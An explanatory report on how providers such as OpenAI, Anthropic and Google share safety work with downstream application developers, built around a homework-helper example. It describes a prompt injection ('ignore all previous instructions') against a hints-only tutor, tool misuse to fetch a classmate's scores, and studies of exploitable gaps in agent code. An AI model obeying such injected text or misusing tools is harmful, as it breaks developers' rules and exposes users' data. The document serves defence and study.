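# How safety practices reach developers who build applications on frontier AI models

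## What model providers leave to application developers

Model providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models and offer them to others. They run their own chatbots and also sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the models. An application developer, also called a "downstream developer" or "integrator", is a person or company that builds a product on a model that someone else trained. A bank that builds a customer-service bot may have lawyers, a safety team and a contact at the provider, but there is also a long tail of many small application developers who have no safety staff and no direct contact with the provider.

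Model providers and application developers share the work of preventing, detecting and limiting harm from applications, using safeguards inside the model or around it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of assessment. "Upstream" safety concerns the model apart from any particular use, for instance whether it will explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in its context of use, as when engineers assess a self-driving car for certain roads, speed limits and weather. Providers do most of the upstream work, while much of the downstream work falls to application developers. Google's *Safety guidance* for its Gemini models says "the onus is on developers to apply these models responsibly." Anthropic calls safety "a shared responsibility". Its article *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* says that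 Anthropic's own safety features are "not failsafe" and describes committed partners as a second line of defense.

### One request through a homework helper

A programmer might spend a few weeks writing a homework helper for ninth-grade algebra that a few hundred students use. When a student types a question, the text goes first to the programmer's own server, where the provider has no part in what happens. The programmer may decide whether students must log in, how to establish their age, and how long a question can be, or may leave these matters undecided. Anthropic asks organizations whose products serve minors to add measures such as age verification, and requires them to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, but the organizations have to build all this themselves.

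Next the application combines the question with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model and that users normally do not see. (OpenAI now calls this a "developer message" and reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI adds.) OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, works through almost the same application. The developer has told the model that it is a math tutor and should give hints, never the full solution. The student submits a problem about the dimensions of a garden and tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve it. If the model obeys, the student has carried out a successful prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text from a user or document as if it were an instruction from the developer. OpenAI wants the model to give only hints and to ask the student how one might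 turn the garden into an equation.

To get that reply, OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's own fixed rules rank highest, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and soft defaults that context alone can override. Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, so the tutor's rule overrides the student's demand. The ranking comes with the model, but the programmer has to write the hints-only rule. Without that rule, the student's request conflicts with nothing and the model should solve the problem. Even if the rule is written, the model may not follow it, since OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

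The provider does most of its share of the safety work during the model call. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* lists training that makes its models refuse requests to sexualize or endanger minors, monitoring across its services, and reports of apparent abuse material to the US clearinghouse for such cases. Google builds in content filters that use classifiers to check text going into or out of a model and flag or block it. According to its *Safety checks* documentation page as of November 2026, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly cross a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If these requests continue, usually for seven days, the customer loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block individual users, currently for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. These measures target severe harms that look much the same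 in every application, so they would not catch a tutoring application that gives away every answer or teaches the quadratic formula incorrectly.

Suppose the helper can also look up a student's past scores. Developers call such an added ability a tool, and the model does not operate it. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the exchange has five steps:

1. The application sends its request along with a list of available tools.
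2. The model answers with the name of a tool and the values to feed into it.
3. The developer's code runs the tool.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its reply or asks for another tool.

The provider supplies a model that should treat the result as information rather than as instructions, and a "strict" setting that makes the request fit the declared format. The setting does not check whether the user is allowed to see the data. If the lookup takes a student number and the model fills it in, a student can ask for a classmate's scores and a correctly formatted request will fetch them. The developer can prevent this by writing code that takes the number from the login instead of from the model. OpenAI gives this advice for refunds, saying that the code should supply the order number when the application already knows it.

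The model's reply comes back to the application as text, and the provider cannot see whether the application displays, shortens or emails it. Google suggests filtering the reply before displaying it. If a classifier flags the reply, the application can show a prepared message or ask the model again, since the same prompt sometimes produces a harmless second answer. The developer has to write the code that does this. The filter is an optional safeguard, which works only if the developer adds it or switches it on, whereas a default applies when the developer chooses nothing.

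### The developer's list

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, as of August 2026, is a good example of what a provider asks of developers who build on its models. The table applies seven of the page's items to the homework helper.

| Task | In the homework helper | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Run questions and replies through a content filter | Offers a free one; "you may wish to" build your own |
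| Adversarial testing | Try to extract full solutions or drag the tutor off topic | "We recommend" |
| Human review | Have a teacher check replies before students use them | Recommended "wherever possible"; "especially critical" in high-stakes fields and for code |
| User registration | Make students log in, perhaps through an existing account | "Should generally" |
| Limits on input and output | Cap the length of questions and replies, or offer a menu of problems | Describes the benefit without asking for it |
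| Problem reports | Give students an address or form that a person monitors | "Should generally" |
| Safety identifiers | Send a code for each student with every request, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one user | "Recommended", "not required" |

OpenAI also advises developers to steer the model with careful prompts, consider whether it suits their purpose, and cancel access keys that may have leaked. On that page, OpenAI does not make any of the seven tasks in the table a condition of using the API. Some products have firmer terms. Anthropic, for example, says it periodically audits organizations that serve minors and may suspend an account that keeps violating its rules.

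The tasks differ considerably in how much work they take and how much they help. A login page is routine work. Human review of every hint would defeat the purpose of a tutor that answers at ten in the evening, so the programmer has to decide what "wherever possible" means here. OpenAI suggests that a cap on the length of user text helps against prompt injection. A cap may well stop long pasted scripts, but the student's attempt in the garden problem is only thirteen words long. Replacing the free text box with a menu of problems would stop that attempt, but it would make the tutor much less useful.

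### Why the provider does not do it all

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, what will happen to its answer, or which safeguards exist outside it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can also draw on account information because it runs the whole product. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes parental controls and the early rollout of a system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor and defaults to the under-18 version when the prediction is uncertain. The homework helper's students have no OpenAI accounts, and a model accessed through the API cannot even distinguish a student from a programmer typing test questions.

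A model provider also can't judge the stakes from the text of a request. Google compares a haiku generator with an application that helps law firms summarize documents and draft contracts. Mistakes in the legal application are likely to do more damage, but the haiku generator may attract a broader public and therefore more attempts at abuse. An application is also less risky if an expert reviews its output before anyone acts on it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises stronger controls for products with livestreaming, image generation or private connections between users, none of which a text-only algebra tutor has.

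Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turn this into a general argument in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They note that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model writes the email without access to the page, so it could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all. Homework is another of their examples, because a model has no information about whether a task is somebody's assignment. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to the blanket form of the claim and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Because Narayanan and Kapoor already grant exceptions, the two positions are closer than their titles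 suggest.

The argument from context, however, applies to only part of OpenAI's list. Only the developer can decide that the tutor gives hints, or monitor the mailbox for complaints. But a provider does not need to know the audience to run a content filter on every reply or reject requests that lack a safety identifier, so leaving these tasks to the developer is a choice. Cost and speed may be factors, and so is OpenAI's stated aim of giving developers "broad latitude". OpenAI trusts the market to punish developers who restrict their users too much.

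Providers also point out that developers have knowledge and control that providers lack. Anthropic tells developers that they are "best positioned to address risks" specific to their deployment, because they control its design, user base and content. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) makes the narrower claim that developers are in the best position to understand the risks of their own products. A developer can understand a risk, though, without knowing how to reduce it. In the same announcement, OpenAI concedes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because this takes both subject expertise and deep knowledge of AI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised OpenAI on the project, adds that developers are often "starting from scratch". The programmer of the homework helper knows that the students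 are about fourteen but may know nothing about content filters. The provider understands content filters but may not know the students' ages, so the application's safety depends heavily on how safety practices get from the provider to the programmer.

### Four steps from a practice to a running application

An optional practice protects anyone only if the application developer learns of it, sees that it applies, implements it correctly and keeps it in place. In the score lookup example, the programmer first has to come across the advice to supply known values, such as the student number, in code. OpenAI's example concerns refunds, so the programmer also has to recognize that the advice applies to school records. Correct implementation means taking the number from the login. Code that took it from something the student typed would also run, but it would give no protection. This is an example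 of API misuse, which means using a programming interface in a way that runs but breaks a rule on which safety or security depends. When the programmer later adds a second tool, perhaps for attendance, that tool needs the same precaution.

Losses at each step multiply. In an invented case, half of the developers get through each of the four:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

Of 1,000 developers, 500 learn about the practice, 250 see that it applies to them, 125 implement it correctly, and about 62 still have it in place later. That is roughly 6%, although no single step loses more than half of the remaining developers.

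The product is exact only if each rate is measured among the developers who passed the step before. Real measurements can easily fail to meet this condition. For example, a researcher who gives a practice to a random group of programmers and counts the correct implementations includes people who would never have found it on their own. If careful programmers tend to pass every step, the true share is higher than the product. In the extreme case, the same half passes all four steps and the share is 50%. If the people who read documentation are the ones who implement the practice badly, the share is lower than the product and could fall to zero.

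Medicine has a comparable model for clinical guidelines, in which a physician becomes aware of a guideline, agrees with it, adopts it and adheres to it. *Reining in Unnecessary Admission EKGs*, a report on a hospital's effort to cut needless heart tracings, summarizes earlier studies in which a median of 54.5% of physicians knew that a guideline existed and about 10% disagreed with any particular guideline. Awareness ranged from 1% to 84% and disagreement from 1% to 91%, so the medians are a poor guide to any single guideline and a worse one to software. Still, they make a loss of about half at the first step more plausible, especially since programmers in the long tail mostly lack physicians' common training and have no license to protect.

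The arithmetic also shows why skipping steps can reach more developers than improving them. With the same invented rates, a campaign that makes every developer aware of the practice raises the final share from about 6% to 12.5%. Sample code that already contains the safeguard lets developers skip the first two steps, which raises the share to 25%. If the provider turns the safeguard on by default, only the last step remains, and 50% of applications keep it. Guidance would need a success rate of about 84% at each of the four steps to match that.

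When a provider turns on a safeguard by default, it reaches developers who never asked for it, and some of them will switch it off when it gets in their way. The provider also sets the default without knowing what each developer knows about their own application. It can apply one filter for obscene text to a million applications, but it cannot make all of them give hints instead of worked solutions, because the person asking for a solution may be a teacher preparing an answer key.

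## What application developers do about safety today

The 50% rates in the four-step calculation are placeholders because nobody has measured the actual rates for applications built on frontier models. Researchers have asked developers about their habits, read the code of open-source projects and examined records of failures. Most of this evidence is about developers who are easy to find, which usually excludes people like the programmer of a homework helper with a few hundred users.

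### What developers report

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 others, all with experience building AI-based software. They also classified the 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

The survey respondents rated eight safety concerns from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important"), and every concern averaged above 4.2. They also rated how seriously they take eight safety practices, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"), and those averages ran from 2.86 to 3.25. Because the scales differ in length, it is fairer to compare how far up its own scale each average sits. The lowest-rated concern sits 80% of the way up, the highest-rated practice 75%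 and the lowest-rated practice 62%. The labels measure different things, so the gap between 80% and 75% means little, but the drop to 62% is harder to attribute to the labels alone.

Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86, and about 13% of respondents never do it. Documentation scored second lowest, at 2.93. Neither takes much technical skill. The programmer of the homework helper could set up an address for problem reports in an afternoon, although someone would then have to read the reports.

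These are the lowest scores among the eight practices in the survey, which included a practice only if at least half of the 18 interviewees had mentioned it. Two of the most obvious safeguards have no survey score because only seven interviewees filtered their models' inputs or outputs, and only seven monitored them.

The developers interviewed also meant different things by "testing". One picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another had a second model grade the output for bias, invented facts and harmful content. Only three of the 18 described working out who their users were and what might be sensitive for them, which is roughly the second of the four steps, seeing that a practice applies. Eight relied on companies to follow safety practice, often trusting the reputation of the company that supplied the model. Relying on the supplier is reasonable for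 the model's training, but it doesn't make the homework helper's score lookup any safer.

When Gao and colleagues asked about obstacles, two tied for the highest score, 4.26 out of 5: too few people, and poor documentation of models and datasets. "You don't have any specialist for the AI safety," one interviewee said. Another had a rule against "untrusted" third-party libraries that did not define the term, so the team had to decide for itself which libraries to trust.

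The respondents' priorities look odd compared with the incident reports. An incident can count under several headings, so the last column adds up to more than 100%.

| Concern | Average importance (out of 5) | Share of 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the data used to adapt a model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of the model's original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
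| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable model | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a model's answers, is the lowest-rated concern but appears in almost a third of the incidents. In a typical case, a company lets software decide whom to lay off without anyone checking. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to such uses. The table supports that conclusion only moderately, because the ratings differ by at most about a third of a point and 81% of respondents still called unintended use very or extremely important. The database also depends on what outsiders notice and submit, so it favors visible failures, such as a self-driving car running a red light,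 over hidden ones, such as a training set full of private photographs. Developers may also reasonably worry more about a rare but serious harm, such as a leak of bank records, than about a common nuisance.

The sample is a bigger problem for anyone interested in frontier APIs. The researchers contacted 667 people on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and interviewed 13 of them, along with five personal contacts. They recruited survey respondents through Prolific, a service that finds people for studies, and 51% of those respondents had built five or fewer such projects. All participants described their own conduct, and the researchers did not check the answers against the code.

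Hugging Face users can download a model and train it further on their own data, which probably explains why data concerns rank highest in the table. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic usually have no training data to inspect and work on prompts and tools instead, so the scores for data practices probably don't apply to them. They seem likely to share the shortage of specialists and the trust in the supplier, perhaps to a greater degree, because they can examine even less of the model.

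### What the code contains

Open-source code lets researchers check developers' safety practices without relying on what developers report. Most of the recent counts cover agents, programs in which a model chooses actions such as editing files or running commands. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, each with at least 100 stars, the site's equivalent of likes. In 148 of them, the agent could run commands that change the computer it runs on. Of those 148, 93% had some approval or authorization control, 70% had a way to isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, and 66% had permission rules.

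Those figures are higher than the interviews would suggest. But Dai and colleagues recorded only that a mechanism was present in the code and did not test whether it worked. They also found projects in which a control covered one route to an action but missed another. Tests that imitate an attacker were rare.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, tried to measure whether the checks are good enough. They examined 496 places in 40 popular agent systems where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. Missing checks leave no trace in code, so the researchers needed an independent standard. One AI agent described each call's purpose. A second read only that description and listed the conditions the call should meet. A third read the code and listed the conditions it enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every stage.

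Of the 496 calls, 82% had checks both before and after the model's reply, but 63% of the expected conditions went unmet, and only 5.3% of the calls met all of them. The 5.3% figure sounds worse than it is, because each call had more than five conditions on average and missing one was enough to fail. The 63% figure is more informative, though it also depends on how demanding the conditions were. The researchers therefore tested some of the gaps by hand. They identified 60 mechanisms that an attacker might exploit and got 38 to work. A small code change stopped all 38.

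One of the systems, Codewhale, runs the model's reply as a program whenever the reply contains a code block marked in a certain way. It checks only whether the reply contains code, not whether anyone has approved running it, but a reviewer counting checks would still have given Codewhale credit for one. The documentation calls the feature "sandboxed", although there is no sandbox.

Weng and colleagues also grade each condition by how hard it is to break, and the homework helper's score lookup can illustrate the grades:

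- **Request in the prompt:** The programmer tells the model to look up only the current student's scores. This fails whenever the model makes a mistake or a student talks it into something else.
- **Check in code:** The program compares the student number in the model's request with the login and rejects a mismatch. This fails only if the check has a bug.
- **No ability to break the rule:** The lookup tool accepts no student number from the model, so the model cannot ask for a classmate's record.

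67% of the conditions that developers put in the prompt were only requests. Human review would catch some of the resulting failures but is often absent. Nearly half of the models' outputs determined what the program did next or ran as code, and no person saw 73% of those.

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies and used a program to sort the text by purpose. Instructions about tools took up about 58% of the words and safety policy about 5%. Word counts are a poor measure of safety, because a rule telling a homework helper to give only hints needs about a dozen words. Most of the prompts are leaks of uncertain accuracy, some come from model providers rather than application developers, and the program sorted only 35 of 48 test passages correctly.

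In a smaller set of prompts covering all 62 companies, Patsakis and colleagues found at least one defense against prompt injection at 35 of them. Most of the 35 relied only on telling the model to keep its prompt secret, which seems a weak defense given that most of the prompts in the collection were leaked. The other companies may have defenses in code, which this method could not detect.

Products without public code are harder to judge. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents and finds no documented guardrails for nine of them and no published internal safety results for 25. Some of these agents may have safeguards that aren't documented. The index also reports that agents sold to consumers come with guardrails built in, while platforms for building agents leave guardrails to their users. This matters for the long tail of developers, because those who use such platforms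 are one step further from the model provider but still have the same safety tasks.

### Failures on record

A security advisory is a public notice that a software package has a flaw. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 advisories on GitHub that mention language-model components, published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. The most common errors were familiar ones that let an attacker insert code or commands into a program, or get harmful data loaded as if it were safe.

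The models do change how an attacker reaches the mistake. The researchers labeled 100 of the advisories by type of risk, allowing more than one label each. Forty-four involved the supply chain, meaning the packages, plugins and models on which an application depends. Twenty involved excessive agency, where a model has more power than it should, and 18 involved prompt injection. Ten involved both of these. In a typical sequence, the attacker's text changes the values that the model passes to a tool, the program fails to check them, and another component executes the result. An unchecked score lookup carries the same risk, though the harm is smaller, such as a leaked grade.

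Advisories mostly describe packages that many developers share. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) covers finished applications, 3,859 of them gathered from Hugging Face. It found that 49% depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability. For 70% of those applications, a fixed version of at least one of their vulnerable libraries was already available. An application may never use the faulty part of a library, so the 49% measures neglected upkeep more than danger.

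Ma and colleagues also searched public discussions for problems in the applications themselves, and confirmed 50 of 459 candidates. In one case, someone opened an account on a chat application and found four conversations belonging to strangers. The 50 confirmed problems are probably an undercount for nearly 4,000 applications, because about 2,500 of the applications had 50 likes or fewer, and an application that few people use or discuss will produce few public complaints whatever its faults. The low score for collecting feedback in the survey by Gao and colleagues also suggests that problems go unreported.

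### Inside a large company

Large companies can spare their developers some of this work. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people on Microsoft product teams and 332 survey responses from its staff, 182 of them about work with language models. Guardrails were already common. In 44.2% of answers, respondents reported extensive ones, such as format checks, block lists and classifiers for prompt injection, and in an overlapping 36.4% they reported automatic alerts when something went wrong.

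Microsoft maintains shared guard lists that set a uniform standard across its products and reduce each team's work. Every team interviewed released new features in stages, first to small groups and later to the public, and some could call on data scientists to write tests. By contrast, one developer on a small team told Gao and colleagues that only a verbal agreement kept devices with sensitive data from leaving the office.

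Some developers with resources were still confused about what counts as protection. One Microsoft interviewee described three guardrails: the model's training, a prompt telling it to avoid legal and medical questions, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues regard only the filter as a real guardrail and speak of a false sense of security. This is slightly unfair to the training, which does stop some harmful replies, but the prompt is only a request to the model. Other teams had guardrails so sensitive that they blocked harmless conversations, and at least one customer complained publicly.

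The survey describes Microsoft in 2024. Fewer than 3% of the 12,878 people who received the invitation replied, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. The results don't show how many Microsoft teams use guardrails now, let alone what very small companies do.

### Somebody else's job

Lack of staff explains part of the gap between concern and practice, and how developers divide up responsibility explains another part. The eight interviewees who relied on companies to follow safety practice were leaving responsibility to the model's supplier. Widder and Nafus (2022) had earlier interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, and many of them left it to whoever would use their work next. These engineers readily agreed that AI systems could cause harm, but they almost always thought someone outside their own team should deal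 with it.

Widder and Nafus trace this habit to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer can use a part through its interface without knowing how it works inside, and its maker doesn't need to know what others will build with it. Modularity makes large systems manageable and has been standard since the 1970s. It also means that the maker of a part can't say who the finished product will harm, and the product's builder can't say what went into the part. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers explain that people who can't answer such questions find it harder to feel responsible for them.

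One engineer in the study had built machine-translation demonstrations from existing open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he hadn't written it. He also did not see biased translations as his problem, since he expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead who worked closer to the customer, making virtual-reality software for defense clients, was relieved that program managers stood between him and the users. Both men were open about their views, and the translation engineer even apologized at the start of the interview because he thought his project was too simple to be of interest.

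The interviews predate the boom in applications built on hosted language models, and many of the participants made components rather than finished products. Still, a frontier model behind an API is one of the most closed components a programmer can buy. Unlike the developer of an open-source translation demo, who can read the framework's code, the programmer of the homework helper sees only the model's input and output.

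Providers now write down which safety tasks belong to developers, but even a clear division of labor can fail in practice. The school may assume that the programmer has tested the tutor, while the programmer assumes that the provider has, and the provider's terms assign testing to the programmer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

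It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from developers thinking that safety is the provider's job. Developers who accept the job but have no time for it will also ship applications without a filter. A clearer statement of duties might persuade the first group to act, but it would only add to the second group's backlog.

### What nobody has counted

No published study has counted the safeguards in a representative sample of small applications built on frontier APIs, so there is no figure for the share that filter the model's replies, check tool requests in code or give users a way to report problems. The projects that Dai and colleagues and Weng and colleagues examined are popular, with at least 100 stars in one study and more than 5,000 in the other. The Hugging Face applications are closer in size to these small applications, but Ma and colleagues counted vulnerabilities in them,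 not safeguards.

The closest available evidence is *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), which studies chatbots that people set up inside ChatGPT. It concludes that more than 95% of custom GPTs lacked adequate protection against attack, and that the builder's practices mattered more than the underlying model. People can build a custom GPT without writing an application or running a server, so the figure is weak evidence about programmers who do both.

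Small applications often give their models less power than popular projects do, so they may need fewer safeguards. A text-only algebra tutor, for example, runs no commands, so it shouldn't be counted as unprotected for lacking a sandbox. Small applications may still miss checks they do need, because a lone programmer is less likely to notice a gap than a project's hundreds of contributors. A useful count would first establish what each application can do and then which safeguards it needs, as Weng and colleagues did for their 40 systems, with access to all of the code.

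Outsiders rarely have that access for commercial products. They can attack a running application and see whether the attack works, but they can't see which safeguard was missing. Model providers can see some of the safeguards developers use. OpenAI, for example, can tell which requests carry a safety identifier and which accounts call its free content filter. It can't see a filter bought from another company, a login page or a teacher who reads the hints before students do. None of the studies described here uses providers' records of this kind.

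## Why developers copy insecure code

Developers who copy a working example get any safeguards it contains, even if they don't know about them or haven't considered whether they need them. Model providers publish such examples for their APIs, often starting with a "quickstart", a short program that sends one request to a model and prints the reply. But developers can copy mistakes and omissions just as easily, and these are hard to notice for someone who hasn't learned which safeguards the application needs.

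Most of the evidence about what developers copy, and why, concerns phone apps and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code. Many programmers now ask an AI assistant instead, but they still have to decide whether to trust code they didn't write.

### Four sources of advice

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in 2016, on whether programmers' sources of information affect the security of their code. They recruited 54 people with some experience of programming for Android. Most were students, and 14 worked or had recently worked as programmers. One group could consult only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and another only two books. The rest could use the books and any website.

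Everyone worked on the same partly finished app, which recorded how much time its user spent at home, at work and elsewhere. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks.

| Task | A secure solution | An insecure solution |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an encrypted connection to a server whose certificate names the wrong site | Make an exception for this one certificate | Accept any certificate |
| Let the developer's other apps use a service in this app | Require proof that the same developer made the other app | Open the service to every app |
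| Store the user's login name and password on the phone | Use storage that only this app can read | Use storage that every app can read |
| Make a button that calls customer support | Use a dialing function that needs no special permission | Use a calling function that needs an extra permission |

A certificate is a signed statement that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. An app that accepts any certificate still encrypts its traffic, but an attacker on the same network can pose as the server and read all of it.

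The researchers checked beforehand that each source contained a secure solution to each task. They didn't mention security in the instructions because they wanted to see whether participants would think of it unprompted. They then counted the functional solutions, meaning code that did the assigned task, and judged the security of each one.

| Source | Functional solutions | Secure | Insecure | Share secure |
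|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |

The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups each attempted about 52 tasks and wrote 18 secure, working solutions, although the last column makes the documentation look much better. The documentation group produced 14 fewer insecure solutions, but it also finished 14 fewer tasks, leaving about 31 unfinished compared with about 17 in the Stack Overflow group.

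Participants who used books did best overall, with the most secure solutions and slightly more functional ones than those who used Stack Overflow. But participants rated books the hardest source to use, one called them "uncool", and only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

### What an unfinished task means outside a laboratory

An unfinished task harms nobody in an experiment, but in a real project its effect depends on what the developer does next. Some developers will drop the feature, in which case the documentation has spared their users an insecure version. Others will spend another hour and get it right, which would mean that the experiment underrates the documentation. Others may look for working code somewhere else.

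The free-choice group suggests that the third outcome is common. All of its members consulted the official documentation, and for nearly all of them it made up between 50% and 85% of the pages they visited. As time ran short, though, they often copied a snippet from Stack Overflow. Their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group, and the difference in security between the two groups was not statistically significant. The free-choice group's conditions were also the most like ordinary work, since few employers forbid programmers to use a search engine.

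Some participants nearly finished the tasks they left incomplete. Acar and colleagues saw people in the documentation and book groups correctly explain the secure approach, and sometimes sketch it, but fail to write code that ran. "I almost have it, but I don't know where to put the permission," one said. A short example would probably have been enough to help them finish. In the connection task, 20 participants mentioned security, but nine of them later gave up because the task seemed too difficult or too slow for a study. At work they might have persisted, or a deadline might have made them give up there too.

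The researchers asked participants to think aloud, and in 79% of the tasks participants never mentioned security. When asked afterwards, they said they had considered it in 60% of the tasks, although the question may have prompted some of those answers. Only four participants typed "secure" or "security" into a search box. In the password-storage task, 16 people mentioned security. Seven of them finished, and all seven wrote a secure solution. Seven is a small number, and these people may have known more to begin with.

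Experience didn't help much either. The professionals finished a median of three tasks, compared with two for everyone else, but the median share of secure solutions was 67% in both groups. With only 14 professionals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Still, it gives little reason to think a small company can solve the problem by hiring an experienced programmer.

The discussions that participants found on Stack Overflow explain some of the results. Of the 41 relevant discussions they opened, 20 contained code ready to copy. In ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten discussed the risk. A few participants recognized the problem and used the code anyway, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea."

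Acar and colleagues also surveyed 295 Android developers. Most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they had solved these problems much as they solved any other. The researchers had emailed 50,000 developers, so fewer than 1% completed the survey. But if the respondents are at all typical, most developers wouldn't think to visit a separate website with vetted security answers.

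### One snippet in 180,000 apps

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.3 million free Android apps and reported that 15.4% contained security-related snippets from Stack Overflow. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet.

Developers publish apps in compiled form, so the researchers couldn't simply search for the text of a snippet. They went through four steps:

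1. They collected 4,019 snippets from Android discussions that call a security library, for example to encrypt data.
2. Reviewers labeled 1,360 of the snippets by hand as secure or insecure. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort the whole set. After they removed duplicates, 1,161 snippets, or 30%, counted as insecure.
3. They converted the snippets and the apps into graphs that show which instructions depend on the results of others.
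4. They counted a match if the graphs were at least 91% similar and the app's code also contained every fixed value and every security-library call in the snippet.

This method still matches a copy if the developer renamed the variables or reordered some lines. It does not match a copy if the developer replaced the sample encryption key, which is sensible because that change may be what makes the code safe. In its best test, the classifier caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones, so it probably missed some insecure code.

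The 97.9% figure depends heavily on a single snippet. It defines a "trust manager", the part of an app that checks certificates, but leaves the checks empty so that every certificate passes. Fischer and colleagues found it in 180,388 of the 196,403 apps with insecure snippets. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps in the study.

The matching method also handles this snippet worst. An empty function has no instructions, and therefore no graph to compare, so the researchers added a special rule that looked for three empty functions with particular names. But those names come from the programming interface, so two programmers who independently switched off the check would write almost the same code. A match is therefore only weak evidence that a developer copied the code from Stack Overflow, though it is good evidence that the app contains the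 flaw. Some developers may not have written the flawed code at all, because an app also includes the code of any libraries it uses.

The researchers acknowledge that a snippet could have reached both Stack Overflow and the apps from a third source, but they point out that snippets with more views appeared in more apps. Copying would produce that pattern, but so would a common problem that sends many people to Stack Overflow and leads many others to the same bad fix. Far more apps also matched code from questions (198,347) than code from answers (40,786), which is odd because people usually post a question when their code doesn't work.

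Breaking the results down by purpose gives a more useful picture.

| Purpose of the code | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a single shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 114 | 698 |
| Hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint | 14 | 4,012 |

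About 14% of the apps had insecure code for encrypted connections, which is alarming wherever that code came from. The apps with insecure snippets of any kind included 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps. But the 97.9% figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone who copies from Stack Overflow ends up with insecure code. For hash functions, where the website had few insecure snippets to copy, secure matches in apps outnumbered insecure ones by almost 300 to one.

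### Votes and reputation

Stack Overflow readers can judge an answer by its up and down votes, by whether the person who asked the question accepted it, and by the reputation points its author has earned from posts that others liked. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) tested whether any of these signals help readers find secure code. They examined 1,429 answers containing Java security code and judged 785 secure and 644 insecure. They included only code that appeared on the site at least twice, so the sample represents advice that people repeat.

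The insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones, and about twice as many views. But a few very popular answers can pull up an average, and a comparison of the answers' ranks showed no significant difference in score. The difference in views was statistically significant but negligible in size. Insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had more time to collect votes. Votes seem to favor neither secure nor insecure answers, which makes them useless as a guide to security.

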